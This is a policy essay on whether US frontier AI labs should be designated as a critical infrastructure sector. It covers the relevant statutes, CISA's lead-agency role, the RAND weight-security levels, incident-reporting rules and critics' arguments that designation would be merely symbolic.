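# Designating AI Labs as Critical Infrastructure: Symbolism, Entrenchment or Real Protection

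## What critical infrastructure designation is and where AI labs stand

The United States government designates an industry, or part of one, as critical infrastructure by formally adding it to its list of critical infrastructure sectors. The list has 16 sectors, including energy, dams, financial services and water, but not artificial intelligence. Several policy groups want the government to add AI, chiefly to protect frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Whether that would help depends on what designation does, which is mostly set out in statutes and presidential directives that predate the labs' products.

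### The definition and the sectors

Congress defined critical infrastructure in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and now section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code. The term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or any combination of these. Because virtual assets can qualify, a lab's software is in principle as eligible as its buildings. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that, under this definition, how critical an asset is depends on the predicted consequences of losing it.

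The definition does not mention sectors, which presidents set by directive. In Presidential Decision Directive 63 of 1998, President Clinton told federal agencies to work with private owners on the systems that the economy and government need for their minimum operations. President George W. Bush issued a successor in December 2003, and President Obama set the current 16 sectors in Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013: energy; water and wastewater; dams; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transport; communications; information technology; chemicals; critical manufacturing; the defence industrial base; food and agriculture; healthcare and public health; emergency services; financial services; commercial facilities; and government facilities. President Biden replaced Obama's directive with National Security Memorandum 22 in April 2024 and kept the same sectors.

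Each sector has a lead agency, officially its sector risk management agency. Obama's directive created the role in its current form, and Congress wrote it into law in the defence authorisation act for 2021, according to the *Section 9002(b) Report* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that coordinates infrastructure protection across the government. A lead agency is the sector's day-to-day contact in Washington. CISA says it also sets priorities with owners and operators, helps manage incidents within its existing legal powers, and provides or arranges technical assistance. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the 2021 act added risk assessment and emergency preparedness to these duties.

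Accounts differ on whether CISA itself leads eight sectors or nine. The official list, CISA's *Sector Risk Management Agencies*, names CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, which assigns some of its sectors to other components: the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard handle transport, and the Federal Protective Service handles government facilities. That leaves CISA with eight: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology and nuclear. Of these, information technology matters most for AI labs.

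### How a new sector gets on the list

The president designates critical infrastructure sectors by directive. Under the 2021 act, the Secretary of Homeland Security reviews the list of sectors and sends the president recommendations. Congress could also create a sector by statute. In practice, the hard part may be finding a lead agency that the rest of the government accepts. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, said the space industry had sought the same status and compared the effort to "trying to find an owner" (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*).

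CISA's 2021 report to the president also proposed four tests for a candidate sector. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 paper in which the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation argues for designating AI, sets them out:

- The candidate is a collection of assets, systems or networks with a common function for the economy, government or society.
- Its disruption would have a debilitating effect on national security, economic security, public health or safety.
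- Existing regulation, policy and governance do not manage the risks of the sector as a whole.
- The sector would gain from the coordination that designation offers.

The tests support a recommendation and do not bind the president. The first and third are difficult to apply to AI. Supporters of designation do not agree on what the sector is. ARI would include model developers, chip makers, data centres and the platforms that deliver AI services, while the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a 17th sector made up of AI data centres. A data-centre sector could leave out a lab that rents all its computing power. On the third test, it is hard to judge whether the information technology sector already does the job, because nobody has settled how far the labs belong to it.

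### Label, mandate and money

Designation alone gives an industry a lead agency, a recognised channel for coordinating with government and other firms, and higher priority for federal help. Johnson reports that this help is often free and includes incident response, services to keep operations running, security software and real-time threat intelligence. He adds that designation matters a lot when departments decide where to spend limited resources. Classified warnings could be very useful to a company that a foreign intelligence service has targeted, though this depends on how fast they arrive and whether the company acts on them.

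Designation does not itself give the lead agency power to issue orders. The partnerships across the 16 sectors are voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service notes that federal initiatives often depend on owners' willingness to take part, invest in security and report breaches that may embarrass them. A mandate, meaning a legal security duty enforced through inspections and penalties, needs a separate legal basis. For example, CISA inspected high-risk chemical plants for years under a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The inspections stopped when Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023, although the chemical sector stayed on the list of critical infrastructure sectors.

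A change of status can still have legal effects that aren't in the directive, because Congress often borrows the 2001 definition or the list of sectors when it writes other laws. In 2022, for example, Congress told CISA to write rules requiring certain companies in critical infrastructure sectors to report serious cyber incidents. It tied those rules to the sectors in Obama's directive, so it is unclear whether a new sector would fall under them automatically. According to SecureWorld, Biden's memorandum also requires lead agencies to produce, every two years, a risk assessment and a plan with minimum security requirements for their sector. An agency could therefore write down what a lab ought to do, but it would still need a statute or some other leverage over the company, such as a government contract, to enforce it.

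Funding also comes separately, through annual appropriations. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A 17th sector with no appropriation of its own would draw on the staff who already serve the existing ones. Before anyone proposed adding AI, CSC 2.0 (2023), the successor to a congressional commission on cyber defence, had already judged the lead agencies' organisation, funding and focus inadequate. Supporters of designation seem to accept that it would not bring funding or other measures by itself, since they request each separately. The American Security Project lists a new sector, federal security baselines, and more money and personnel for CISA as separate requests. ARI asks the president for the designation and Congress for the rest.

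Designating a sector also leaves open which companies and sites within it deserve attention, and the government has a poor record of deciding this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's national database of assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks alongside nuclear plants. Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a second, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top tier, but officials and companies still told the GAO in 2022 that it was of little use. Auburn University (2025) concludes that thirty years of broadening the term "critical infrastructure" have made it less useful for setting priorities. An AI sector would face the same problem from the start, because it would group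 a handful of frontier labs with thousands of smaller firms until someone ranked them.

The federal system that a new sector would join has changed. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended an arrangement that had given companies and officials a legal framework for confidential talks since 2006. Days later President Trump signed an order that shifts more responsibility for preparedness to states and localities and calls for new national policy documents, which had not appeared by March 2026. CISA has since gained a programme called ANCHOR-CI. Hayden told CyberScoop that it lets the agency call ad hoc meetings with companies about new threats. The sector system survives for now. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that CISA, under the strategy it published in October 2026, still plans to work through sector lead agencies.

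### What a state attacker may want from a lab

A state attacker is a foreign government or a group working for one. The target that security researchers discuss most is a lab's model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. Distillation is a cheaper method related to theft, in which a rival sends a model many questions and trains its own system on the answers. This requires only a customer's access, so better security for the weights does not prevent it.

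An attacker might prefer to corrupt a model and leave it in place. ARI describes poisoned training data and supply chain tampering that can leave a system carrying malicious code while it appears to work well. Because many products rely on a few models, one such flaw could affect many of them. An attacker might also want to shut the service down. Data centres are large, fixed and hard to hide, and Johnson notes that Iranian drones have already struck some of Amazon's.

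The statutory definition, which Congress wrote in 2001 with disruption in mind, fits disruption of a lab better than theft of its model weights. The harm from theft comes from the stolen copy, while the lab still has its model and can keep operating. A lab designated because the country depends on it would still have a lead agency for every kind of threat, including theft. But an advocate who cites the risk of theft must also show that losing the lab's services would be debilitating, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

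For theft there is a common yardstick. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, defined five security levels by the attacker that a lab could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker the lab can probably withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals who take opportunities as they find them |
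| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The gap between the fourth and fifth levels is by far the largest. RAND assumed that an operation at the fourth level would cost up to about $10 million, and one at the fifth up to about $1 billion. It thought SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and that a lab would probably need help from the national security community to get there. This is a serious argument for some government role, but not necessarily for a sector designation. The scale also covers only the theft of weights, so a lab could score well on it and still lose its power supply.

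### The legal position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, neither a president nor Congress has made AI a critical infrastructure sector. In recent official texts, "super intelligence", or SI, means artificial intelligence, because President Trump signed an order on 29 September replacing the older term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

On 25 November, the White House published *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America's Critical Infrastructure* (2026). According to EdexLive's wire report, *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, the effort includes a reorganisation of cyber policy teams, joint work with technology companies on testing advanced models, and an exemption for CISA from hiring limits. CISA has added more than 200 people under the exemption and expects to add over 400 more. The wire report mentions no new critical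 infrastructure sector.

A week later the National Cyber Director's office, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA issued a joint statement, summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), on what the newest models can do to cryptography. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a sentence from it that puts SI developers, cloud companies and chip makers in one group and "our critical infrastructure providers" in another. This grouping is weak evidence of the labs' status, because a press statement does not formally classify anyone and this one also lists "technology" among the critical sectors.

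Congress has focused on reviewing models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before other partners receive it. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require an NSA review. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) describes two further proposals. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national rules for model testing and auditing, and another plan would create renewable federal charters for AI companies, with inspectors who could order an emergency shutdown. As MeriTalk and Broadband Breakfast describe them, none of these measures would add a critical infrastructure sector, although the American AI Security Act and the charter plan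 would impose binding duties, which designation does not. Their prospects are uncertain. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for AI laws but that divided government will limit what passes.

The companies are carrying out a voluntary accord they signed with the president in September. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that they have promised internal control teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and want an independent board to first meet by 31 January 2027.

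It is unclear whether AI labs already belong to the information technology sector. The sector covers suppliers of software, hardware and computing services, and a lab that sells access to a model over the internet looks like one of them. The status of data centres is somewhat clearer. In testimony to a House subcommittee, the retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery (2026) treated them as components of the communications and information technology sectors. But CISA's acting director regards AI as a capability that critical infrastructure makes possible, according to GovCIO's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, and Hayden spoke of frontier models as something the government will cover one day, through a new or existing sector. He also said that CISA's director can now add individual companies to existing sectors. Most likely, labs fall within information technology by default,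 as software suppliers, with CISA as their nominal lead agency and no arrangements for their particular risks. The government may also have put a particular data centre on its classified list of assets, but outsiders cannot check.

Supporters of designation say it would give one agency clear responsibility for the labs' security and could lead to enforceable standards and funding. Sceptics answer that a label without a mandate or a budget would leave the labs as exposed to a capable state as they are today. Some critics expect the companies to use the status to gain prestige and government favour and to resist regulation. Others fear entrenchment, because any resulting security duties would cost a new competitor proportionally more than they would cost OpenAI or Google. Some worry that an official list would point attackers to the most valuable targets, while others hope that visible government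 backing would deter them. Others would protect the labs through existing sectors, contracts or new statutes, or would grant the designation only with conditions.

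## The case for designation as a first step to protection

Supporters of designation argue that the United States already depends on AI from a few companies, that foreign states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it, and that the companies cannot hold off those states without government help. Designation would put one agency in charge of organising that help, and standards and money could follow. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov make the fullest version of this argument in their paper for ARI.

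### How ARI applies the four tests

The paper argues that AI passes each of CISA's four tests for a new sector. To show that AI assets have a common function, ARI defines the sector as the organisations, facilities and technologies that exist mainly to develop, train, deploy or run AI systems. Other infrastructure also counts if a company builds it specifically for AI computing, so a power plant on a data-centre campus would belong to both the energy and AI sectors. This definition is very broad, and ARI wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to narrow it by sorting AI systems by how advanced they are, how people use them and how much harm they could do.

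Much of ARI's evidence that disruption would be debilitating is about how widely people use AI. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey, 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications daily or several times a week. Banks use AI to detect fraud, and the armed forces have used it for logistics, planning and, in operations in Iran, real-time targeting. In *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice quotes Maksimov warning that an attack could incapacitate health care, finance and manufacturing at once. Usage figures don't show that, because these surveys didn't measure what would stop without AI. The military uses are more persuasive than office use, since an office that loses its chatbot for a week may keep working, only more slowly.

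ARI's argument about concentration is stronger. Many products rely on a few models with overlapping training data, so several models could fail in the same way at the same time. In July 2025 an attacker inserted malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker compromised a tool built around a model, not the model itself, but the case shows how far one compromise can spread through official channels.

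ARI also describes ways to disrupt AI through its suppliers. Most AI data centres have backup power only for short outages, and the large transformers that serve them can take months or years to replace. Their internet traffic passes through a small number of exchange points. Most of these weaknesses lie in the energy and communications sectors, which already have lead agencies. A lead agency for AI could press those agencies to give data centres more attention, but it could not order a utility to guard a substation.

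The third test is whether existing arrangements already manage the risks. ARI says that no authority governs AI's risks on the scale required. The American Security Project similarly claims that when someone attacks a data centre, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks, coordinating with industry and leading a national response. On paper this is an overstatement, since CISA leads the information technology sector, which probably includes data centres. But the claim may still describe what would happen in practice.

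Two other industries recently failed to become sectors, but ARI argues that AI is different. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy (industries built on biological science), but President Biden added neither in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one did not make sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough. ARI replies that space already had regulators, such as the Federal Communications Commission for satellite communications, while AI has none of comparable reach. It adds that data poisoning, distillation and the theft of model weights have no parallel in other sectors. The point about distinctive risks is fair, but the point about regulators does not answer the officials' objection that space was already part of many sectors, and ARI describes AI in the same way.

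The remaining benefit comes from coordination. A lab has commercial reasons to protect its own models, but ARI notes that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". No lab has much reason to pay for the security of a rival's model or a regional power grid, even if the country depends on both. How much this argument supports a government role depends on what labs can fund themselves.

### What labs cannot do for themselves

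*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) estimates that a lab could reach SL3, which is enough to stop criminal syndicates, within about a year and, with private investment, SL4 in two to three years. It estimates that SL5, the level meant to resist the most capable states, would take at least five years and require active support from national security agencies.

Labs have difficulty protecting themselves partly because they see little classified intelligence. A lab may not know that a foreign service is trying to recruit one of its engineers, or which methods that service has used elsewhere. Government agencies can supply counterintelligence support and secure sites with classified protections. They can also test a lab's defences with attack methods that private testers cannot easily reproduce. The other reason is weak incentives. According to Gekker and colleagues, each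 extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the country and not to the company that pays.

These estimates are expert judgement, and some of the experts have a stake in them. Three of the paper's writers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs and governments, and they disclose that it could profit from their recommendations. RAND asked independent reviewers to check for this. Two of the writers also led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, so the new paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

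Lab security staff have helped to work out the same problem in more detail. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted requirements for a nonprofit task force whose contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy. They plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and years to work. Their draft would:

- disconnect the network used for research and training from all outside networks
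- keep model weights in isolated enclaves, with a physical limit on how much data can leave
- build facilities to a version of the standard that intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive secrets
- require two people to approve any critical operation on a protected model.

A rich enough company could probably do most of this. Vetting staff is harder, because a company cannot run government security clearances. The task force proposes five levels of company-run checks as the best private substitute, but it leaves open whether these would be good enough against a top intelligence service. If they aren't, it suggests that labs seek classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority. Designation could help with information sharing, but it would not give a lab a classified contract or change the law on background checks.

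At least one lab has acknowledged the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier safety policy in which Anthropic aimed its security standard at criminals, insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against theft by state-level attackers.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025, although attackers had breached leading AI companies in other ways. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because a lab might not notice that someone had copied them. Without a record of thefts by states, estimates of the danger rest on what states could do. Securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years, according to the same report, which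 is a good reason to start before a theft is confirmed.

I would expect most security specialists to accept from this that labs need government help against the top states.

The evidence that this help should come through designation is weaker. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for AI security, and neither the ten most important nor the ten most cost-effective include creating a new critical infrastructure sector. The experts ranked a national policy for deterring theft and sabotage first in importance, information sharing second, and joint public and private investment sixth. However, only 14 people took part in the workshop where these options were scored. A supporter could also fairly say that designation is a way to achieve several of them.

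### Who has asked for it

In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic recommended treating the advanced AI sector as "something akin to 'critical infrastructure'", but only in how closely government and companies work together on security. It also suggested that AI could become a special sub-sector of information technology, to improve cooperation and information sharing among labs and agencies. This is a smaller request than ARI's because it would not need a 17th sector.

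Anthropic's post proposing designation also described a way to mandate security measures without it. Anthropic thought the measures could begin as voluntary arrangements and that the government might later make them compulsory through procurement or regulation. It pointed out that software companies had invested heavily in secure development after a 2021 executive order led to new conditions for federal contracts. Because many labs run their models on the computers of large cloud providers, conditions on those providers' contracts could have nearly the same effect as general regulation.

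Anthropic's later requests are more specific. In 2025 it asked for faster security clearances for people in the AI industry, closer cooperation with the intelligence services of the United States and its closest allies, and new security standards for data centres. In June 2026 it proposed requiring frontier developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, disclose incidents and answer to the government (Anthropic, 2026). These requirements mainly concern harm that a model could do to the public, and designation would not create any of them.

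Two former officials expect the labs to be covered eventually. Matt Hayden expects this for frontier models at the very least. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that he expects it for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic and for data-centre operators. Both men know how the system works, and both now work in the security and infrastructure business. They are predicting what the government will do, not whether it will help. Kolasky warned against adding a sector and telling it to work like the other 16, because those 16 work so differently.

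Supporters also disagree about what should follow designation. Travis Rosiek, an executive at the data-security company Rubrik, argued in SC Media for immediate designation as a source of resources, not a "regulatory hammer". ARI, by contrast, wants standards that the government can enforce. Rosiek also wants agencies and companies to assume that attackers will get in and to plan for fast recovery. That makes sense when a service has gone down, but it does little about stolen weights, because restoring a backup doesn't undo the theft.

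### From the label to protection

ARI asks the president to designate AI as critical infrastructure in a national security memorandum that would also start much of the other work of protecting it. The memorandum would name a lead agency, add AI to the national risk management plan that goes to the president every two years, and identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage. It would direct the intelligence agencies to assess risks to AI and share their findings with industry where the law allows. The lead agency could also coordinate financing, faster permits and the use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

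ARI wants Congress to give the executive branch powers to set security baselines. It suggests that Congress tell CISA to set up a task force to audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of data centres and develop enforceable standards with AI companies. It also wants Congress to fund research grants through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency.

The table sets out the steps between the label and better protection.

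| Step | Who must act, and under what authority | Could it happen without designation? |
|---|---|---|
| Designation | The president, by directive, or Congress, by statute | No |
| Lead agency | The president or Congress, by directive or by law | In part: the president could give an agency the job by executive order |
| Industry council | The companies, with the Department of Homeland Security setting terms for confidential talks | Yes |
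| Shared intelligence | The intelligence agencies, within the rules on classified information | Yes |
| List of the most important companies | CISA, under Biden's 2024 memorandum | Yes, if CISA treats labs as part of an existing sector |
| Standards | CISA and NIST for voluntary standards; Congress for enforceable ones, or agencies through contracts | Yes |
| Funding | Congress, through appropriations | Yes |

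Naming a lead agency is the step that depends most on designation. Under the U.S. Code, an agency cannot formally lead on AI unless AI is in a designated sector. ARI wants CISA to have this role. Maksimov told Johnson that CISA already coordinates across government and has experience with eight other sectors. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have recently played larger parts in AI policy, and Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over who leads.

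An industry council would let the labs agree on common problems and raise them jointly with the lead agency. The SL5 task force already brings together security staff from labs, data-centre operators and government, although it has no official status. CISA can also use ANCHOR-CI, a programme that began in July 2026, though Kolasky said it was still unclear whether it would improve on the earlier arrangements.

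Some intelligence sharing has already begun without the designation of a new sector. In April 2026 the White House science office described "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models and, according to ARI, directed federal agencies to work with companies on information sharing and countermeasures. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) describes another such arrangement under the executive order of June 2026, in which developers can work with the government to choose trusted partners who receive new models early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

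Supporters have a good reply to all this: the fact that something could happen without designation doesn't mean that it will. The April memorandum and the June order each deal with a particular problem, and a different president could easily drop them. The list of sectors has lasted much longer, unchanged since 2013. A lead agency would also have a standing duty to keep working on lab security after public attention moved elsewhere, and it would have a reason to ask Congress for money each year. I think this is the most persuasive part of the supporters' case,

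 though it rests on the lead agency having the staff and the will to do the job.

### Whether designation would trigger incident reporting

ARI says that designation would bring the AI sector under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). This would be a significant exception to the rule that designation creates no binding duties. CIRCIA will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

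These duties are not yet in force. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The government has not released the text, as the law firm Wiley Rein notes in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

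CISA's cyber incident reporting rule may cover the largest labs whether or not the president designates AI. The 2024 proposal would generally apply to any company in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that exceeds the small-business size limit. CISA estimated that this would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the size limit, so their coverage depends mainly on whether they belong to the information technology sector. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains that CISA proposed to determine sector membership from sector plans, many of which date from 2015 and were not written for regulation. The final rule could be narrower than the proposal, because companies and members of Congress complained about the proposal's breadth.

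A new sector might not settle whether the law covers labs either, because the U.S. Code still ties coverage to the sectors in Obama's directive, and AI is not one of them. CISA or a court could read the reference as including sectors that a president adds later, or Congress could amend the law, but ARI's claim that a memorandum would be enough is uncertain. A badly drafted memorandum could even let a lab argue that it had moved from the information technology sector to one the law does not cover. The president could avoid this by keeping AI within information technology, as Anthropic suggested in 2023, or by stating that labs belong to both sectors.

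CISA could also address the labs directly in its rule. The U.S. Code requires CISA to consider, when deciding which entities to cover, how likely a foreign country is to target them and what a compromise would do to national security. Both factors favour including frontier labs.

Reporting would help most after an attack. The theft of model weights would probably count as a substantial loss of confidentiality, and a quick report could help CISA warn other labs that the same attacker might try next. CISA's duty under the U.S. Code to share anonymised reports extends to technology providers and security researchers, so CISA could issue those warnings without a new sector for AI. But a company can only report a theft it has noticed, and reporting does not prevent the theft.

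### Protection with and without designation

Most of the steps that supporters want could happen without designation, and some have begun. The value of designation is therefore the protection it adds to what labs would have had anyway. Bringing a standard forward by three years would count as three years of added protection, while intelligence that an agency would have shared with a lab regardless would not count.

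Suppose that labs get strong protection only if an agency takes charge of their security, Congress then passes an enforceable standard, and Congress then funds it. The chance of all three is the product of the three probabilities.

| Invented scenario | Agency takes charge | Congress passes a standard | Congress funds it | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No designation | 50% | 30% | 50% | 7.5% |
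| Designation affects only the agency | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |
| Designation also encourages Congress | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Designation makes Congress complacent | 90% | 15% | 50% | 6.75% |

If designation affects only the agency, it adds 6 percentage points, because 7.5 of the 13.5 points would exist without it. If it also encourages Congress to legislate, it adds 15 points. If it leads members of Congress to conclude that the problem is being handled, it leaves the labs slightly worse off than before, even though an agency is much more likely to be in charge.

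The effect on theft is smaller still. If a funded standard would cut the chance of theft from 40 percent to 20 percent, adding 6 percentage points to the chance of getting that standard would reduce the overall chance of theft by 1.2 points. This could still be worth doing, since a directive costs little to issue and a stolen frontier model could do great harm. But the result depends far more on how Congress would respond to designation than on whether an agency takes charge.

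## The case that designation would be symbolic

Critics who call designation symbolic make three complaints. The first is that the label brings no duties or money. The second is that CISA, the agency that would probably have to act on it, has lost staff and influence. The third is that Congress defined critical infrastructure by what would happen if an asset stopped working, whereas the main fear about AI labs is that someone will copy their model weights without disrupting the labs' operations. Each complaint needs its own answer, because more money for CISA, for example, would not change the definition.

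### A label without duties or money

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs complained in May 2026 that Washington keeps "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". About a week earlier, a House subcommittee had heard evidence on making AI data centres a critical infrastructure sector. Krell told ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, that policymakers "trade substance for ceremony" if agencies like CISA lose capacity while data centres grow in importance. He was talking about data centres, not labs, and he thought designation could help if it settled who was responsible and produced a plan for incidents too big for one company to handle.

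Matt Wyckhouse, who runs the security company Finite State, told the same site that designation was only a starting point. He wanted operators to show what technology is inside their buildings, where it came from and whether it has known weaknesses, because an attack on a data centre may begin long before, in a supplier's firmware. Someone has to inspect the equipment to find bad firmware, and designation gives nobody the power to insist on an inspection.

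Yinuo Geng had gone further in 2023, when the Biden administration was revising Obama's directive and some people wanted cloud computing to become a sector. In *Why a Critical Infrastructure Designation for Cloud Won't Enhance Security*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, she argued that the label would add very little. Part of her objection was that cloud companies are too varied to treat alike. They provide rented storage, platforms for building software, finished software, and, in the case of some smaller firms, tools that connect all of these. The sector's boundary also keeps moving as more computing happens on devices close to the user. An AI sector would have the same trouble, as its supporters' competing definitions show.

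Geng then divided the risks of cloud computing into outages and the loss or misuse of data. Cloud companies already have a commercial reason to recover quickly from an outage, and she worried that the expectation of federal support could weaken competition. Data losses often happen because a customer has set up its storage wrongly. The remedy is clearer contracts and better training for the hospitals, utilities and other organisations that use the cloud. The government can provide that training through the existing critical infrastructure sectors.

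Her point about outages applies fairly well to AI labs, which also lose business when their services fail. But competition mainly rewards fast recovery, and the public can still bear most of the losses from a short outage. In October 2025 a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. It lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars, according to Montgomery, the retired rear admiral who testified to a House subcommittee in April 2026.

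The argument about data does not carry over to model weights. Geng describes the usual worry with the cloud as how customers use it, more than the provider's own security. Customers of a closed AI model never hold its weights, so customer training cannot protect the weights. Nearly all of the protection has to come from the lab and the companies that host its systems. Her case against a cloud sector is therefore weakest on the security of model weights, which is what worries people most about labs.

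### Why space and the bioeconomy stayed off the list

*The Race for More Space* (Cavanaugh, 2023) made a similar argument against the Space Infrastructure Act, a bill to make space the 17th sector. In the version that SpaceNews published, Brian Cavanaugh, who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and the White House, said that designating space "puts form over substance". He saw no critical service in space that the 16 sectors didn't already include. A satellite that carries phone calls, for instance, belongs to communications. He argued that a new sector would not oblige Congress to spend more and could spread the existing money and attention more thinly: "Making everything a priority simply means nothing is a priority." He also feared that it would cut space companies off from the sectors they serve.

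Biden's officials reasoned much as Cavanaugh did when they kept space off the list in 2024. But they rejected the bioeconomy because they thought it lacked distinctive risks.

Montgomery disputes the decision on space, saying that CISA's 2021 report acknowledged that space systems should be a sector and that the administration "failed to act". ARI describes the report more cautiously, as a proposal to evaluate space, so CISA's support may have been weaker than Montgomery suggests. His better argument is that overlap between sectors is a reason to create a new one. CISA deals with satellite communications but sees only a fraction of what happens in orbit, while NASA, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and others each handle some of the rest. He wants NASA to lead, with extra funding but no power to regulate, because he thinks the purpose is to organise the government, not to control the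 industry.

ARI's point about AI's distinctive threats deals with the objection to a bioeconomy sector. To answer the objection to a space sector, supporters of an AI sector need something like Montgomery's argument about overlap.

The advice to use existing policy is weaker for AI than for space because less policy exists, which helps the supporters of designation. When Cavanaugh gave Congress that advice about space, a good deal was already in place: a presidential directive on the cybersecurity of space systems, a working group across several sectors, and a centre through which firms share threat information. Samuel Visner (2026), who testified for that centre, says that it set up a watch centre in Colorado Springs in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems, and has announced hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The space industry did this without a sector of its own,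 which is good evidence that firms can organise themselves before the government designates them. But the federal measures aimed at AI labs so far mostly deal with particular problems, such as distillation and early access to new models.

The advice that comes with designation is also weaker when the government does not finish its own plans. The latest final version of the national infrastructure protection plan dates from 2013. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security promised to replace it in 2025, but Montgomery says it still had not done so by April 2026.

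Supporters have a slightly stronger case on funding than critics allow. According to SpaceNews, designation brings possible emergency federal funding after a major disruption, and steadier access to federal decisions through the sector councils. Emergency funding might pay to restore a service but would come too late to prevent a theft. Access is useful if federal officials have the time and knowledge to act on what the labs tell them.

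### CISA's weakness as a lead agency

Montgomery's testimony is the most detailed recent account of CISA's staffing and budget. By CISA's own assessment, 40 percent of positions in its key mission areas were vacant. The president's 2027 budget proposed cutting the agency by a further $707 million. Stakeholder engagement, which covers much of CISA's contact with companies, would lose $58 million, or 65 percent of its funding, and risk management would lose half. Press reports in 2025 had already put staff losses in the Stakeholder Engagement Division as high as 95 percent.

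A lead agency exists largely to understand a sector's risks and stay in touch with its companies, so these proposed cuts fell on the work that designation is supposed to start. Montgomery campaigns for a larger CISA, so he is not a neutral witness. But he does not oppose new sectors, and he gave these figures in the same testimony in which he asked Congress to designate space as critical infrastructure.

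CISA's record in the communications sector suggests that the problem is older than the cuts. In 2021 the GAO found that CISA had never assessed whether its programmes to support communications companies worked. The GAO's recommendation to do so was still open five years later, so Montgomery concludes that CISA "does not know if the agency is actually useful to the sector". The most recent public plan for the sector dates from 2015. CISA gave the GAO a new one in September 2025, but companies in the sector apparently can't find it online.

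The government has not collected the evidence needed to tell how much protection a company gets from having CISA as its lead agency, so nobody can say how much an AI lab would gain from designation. Designation could help a lab a great deal or hardly at all.

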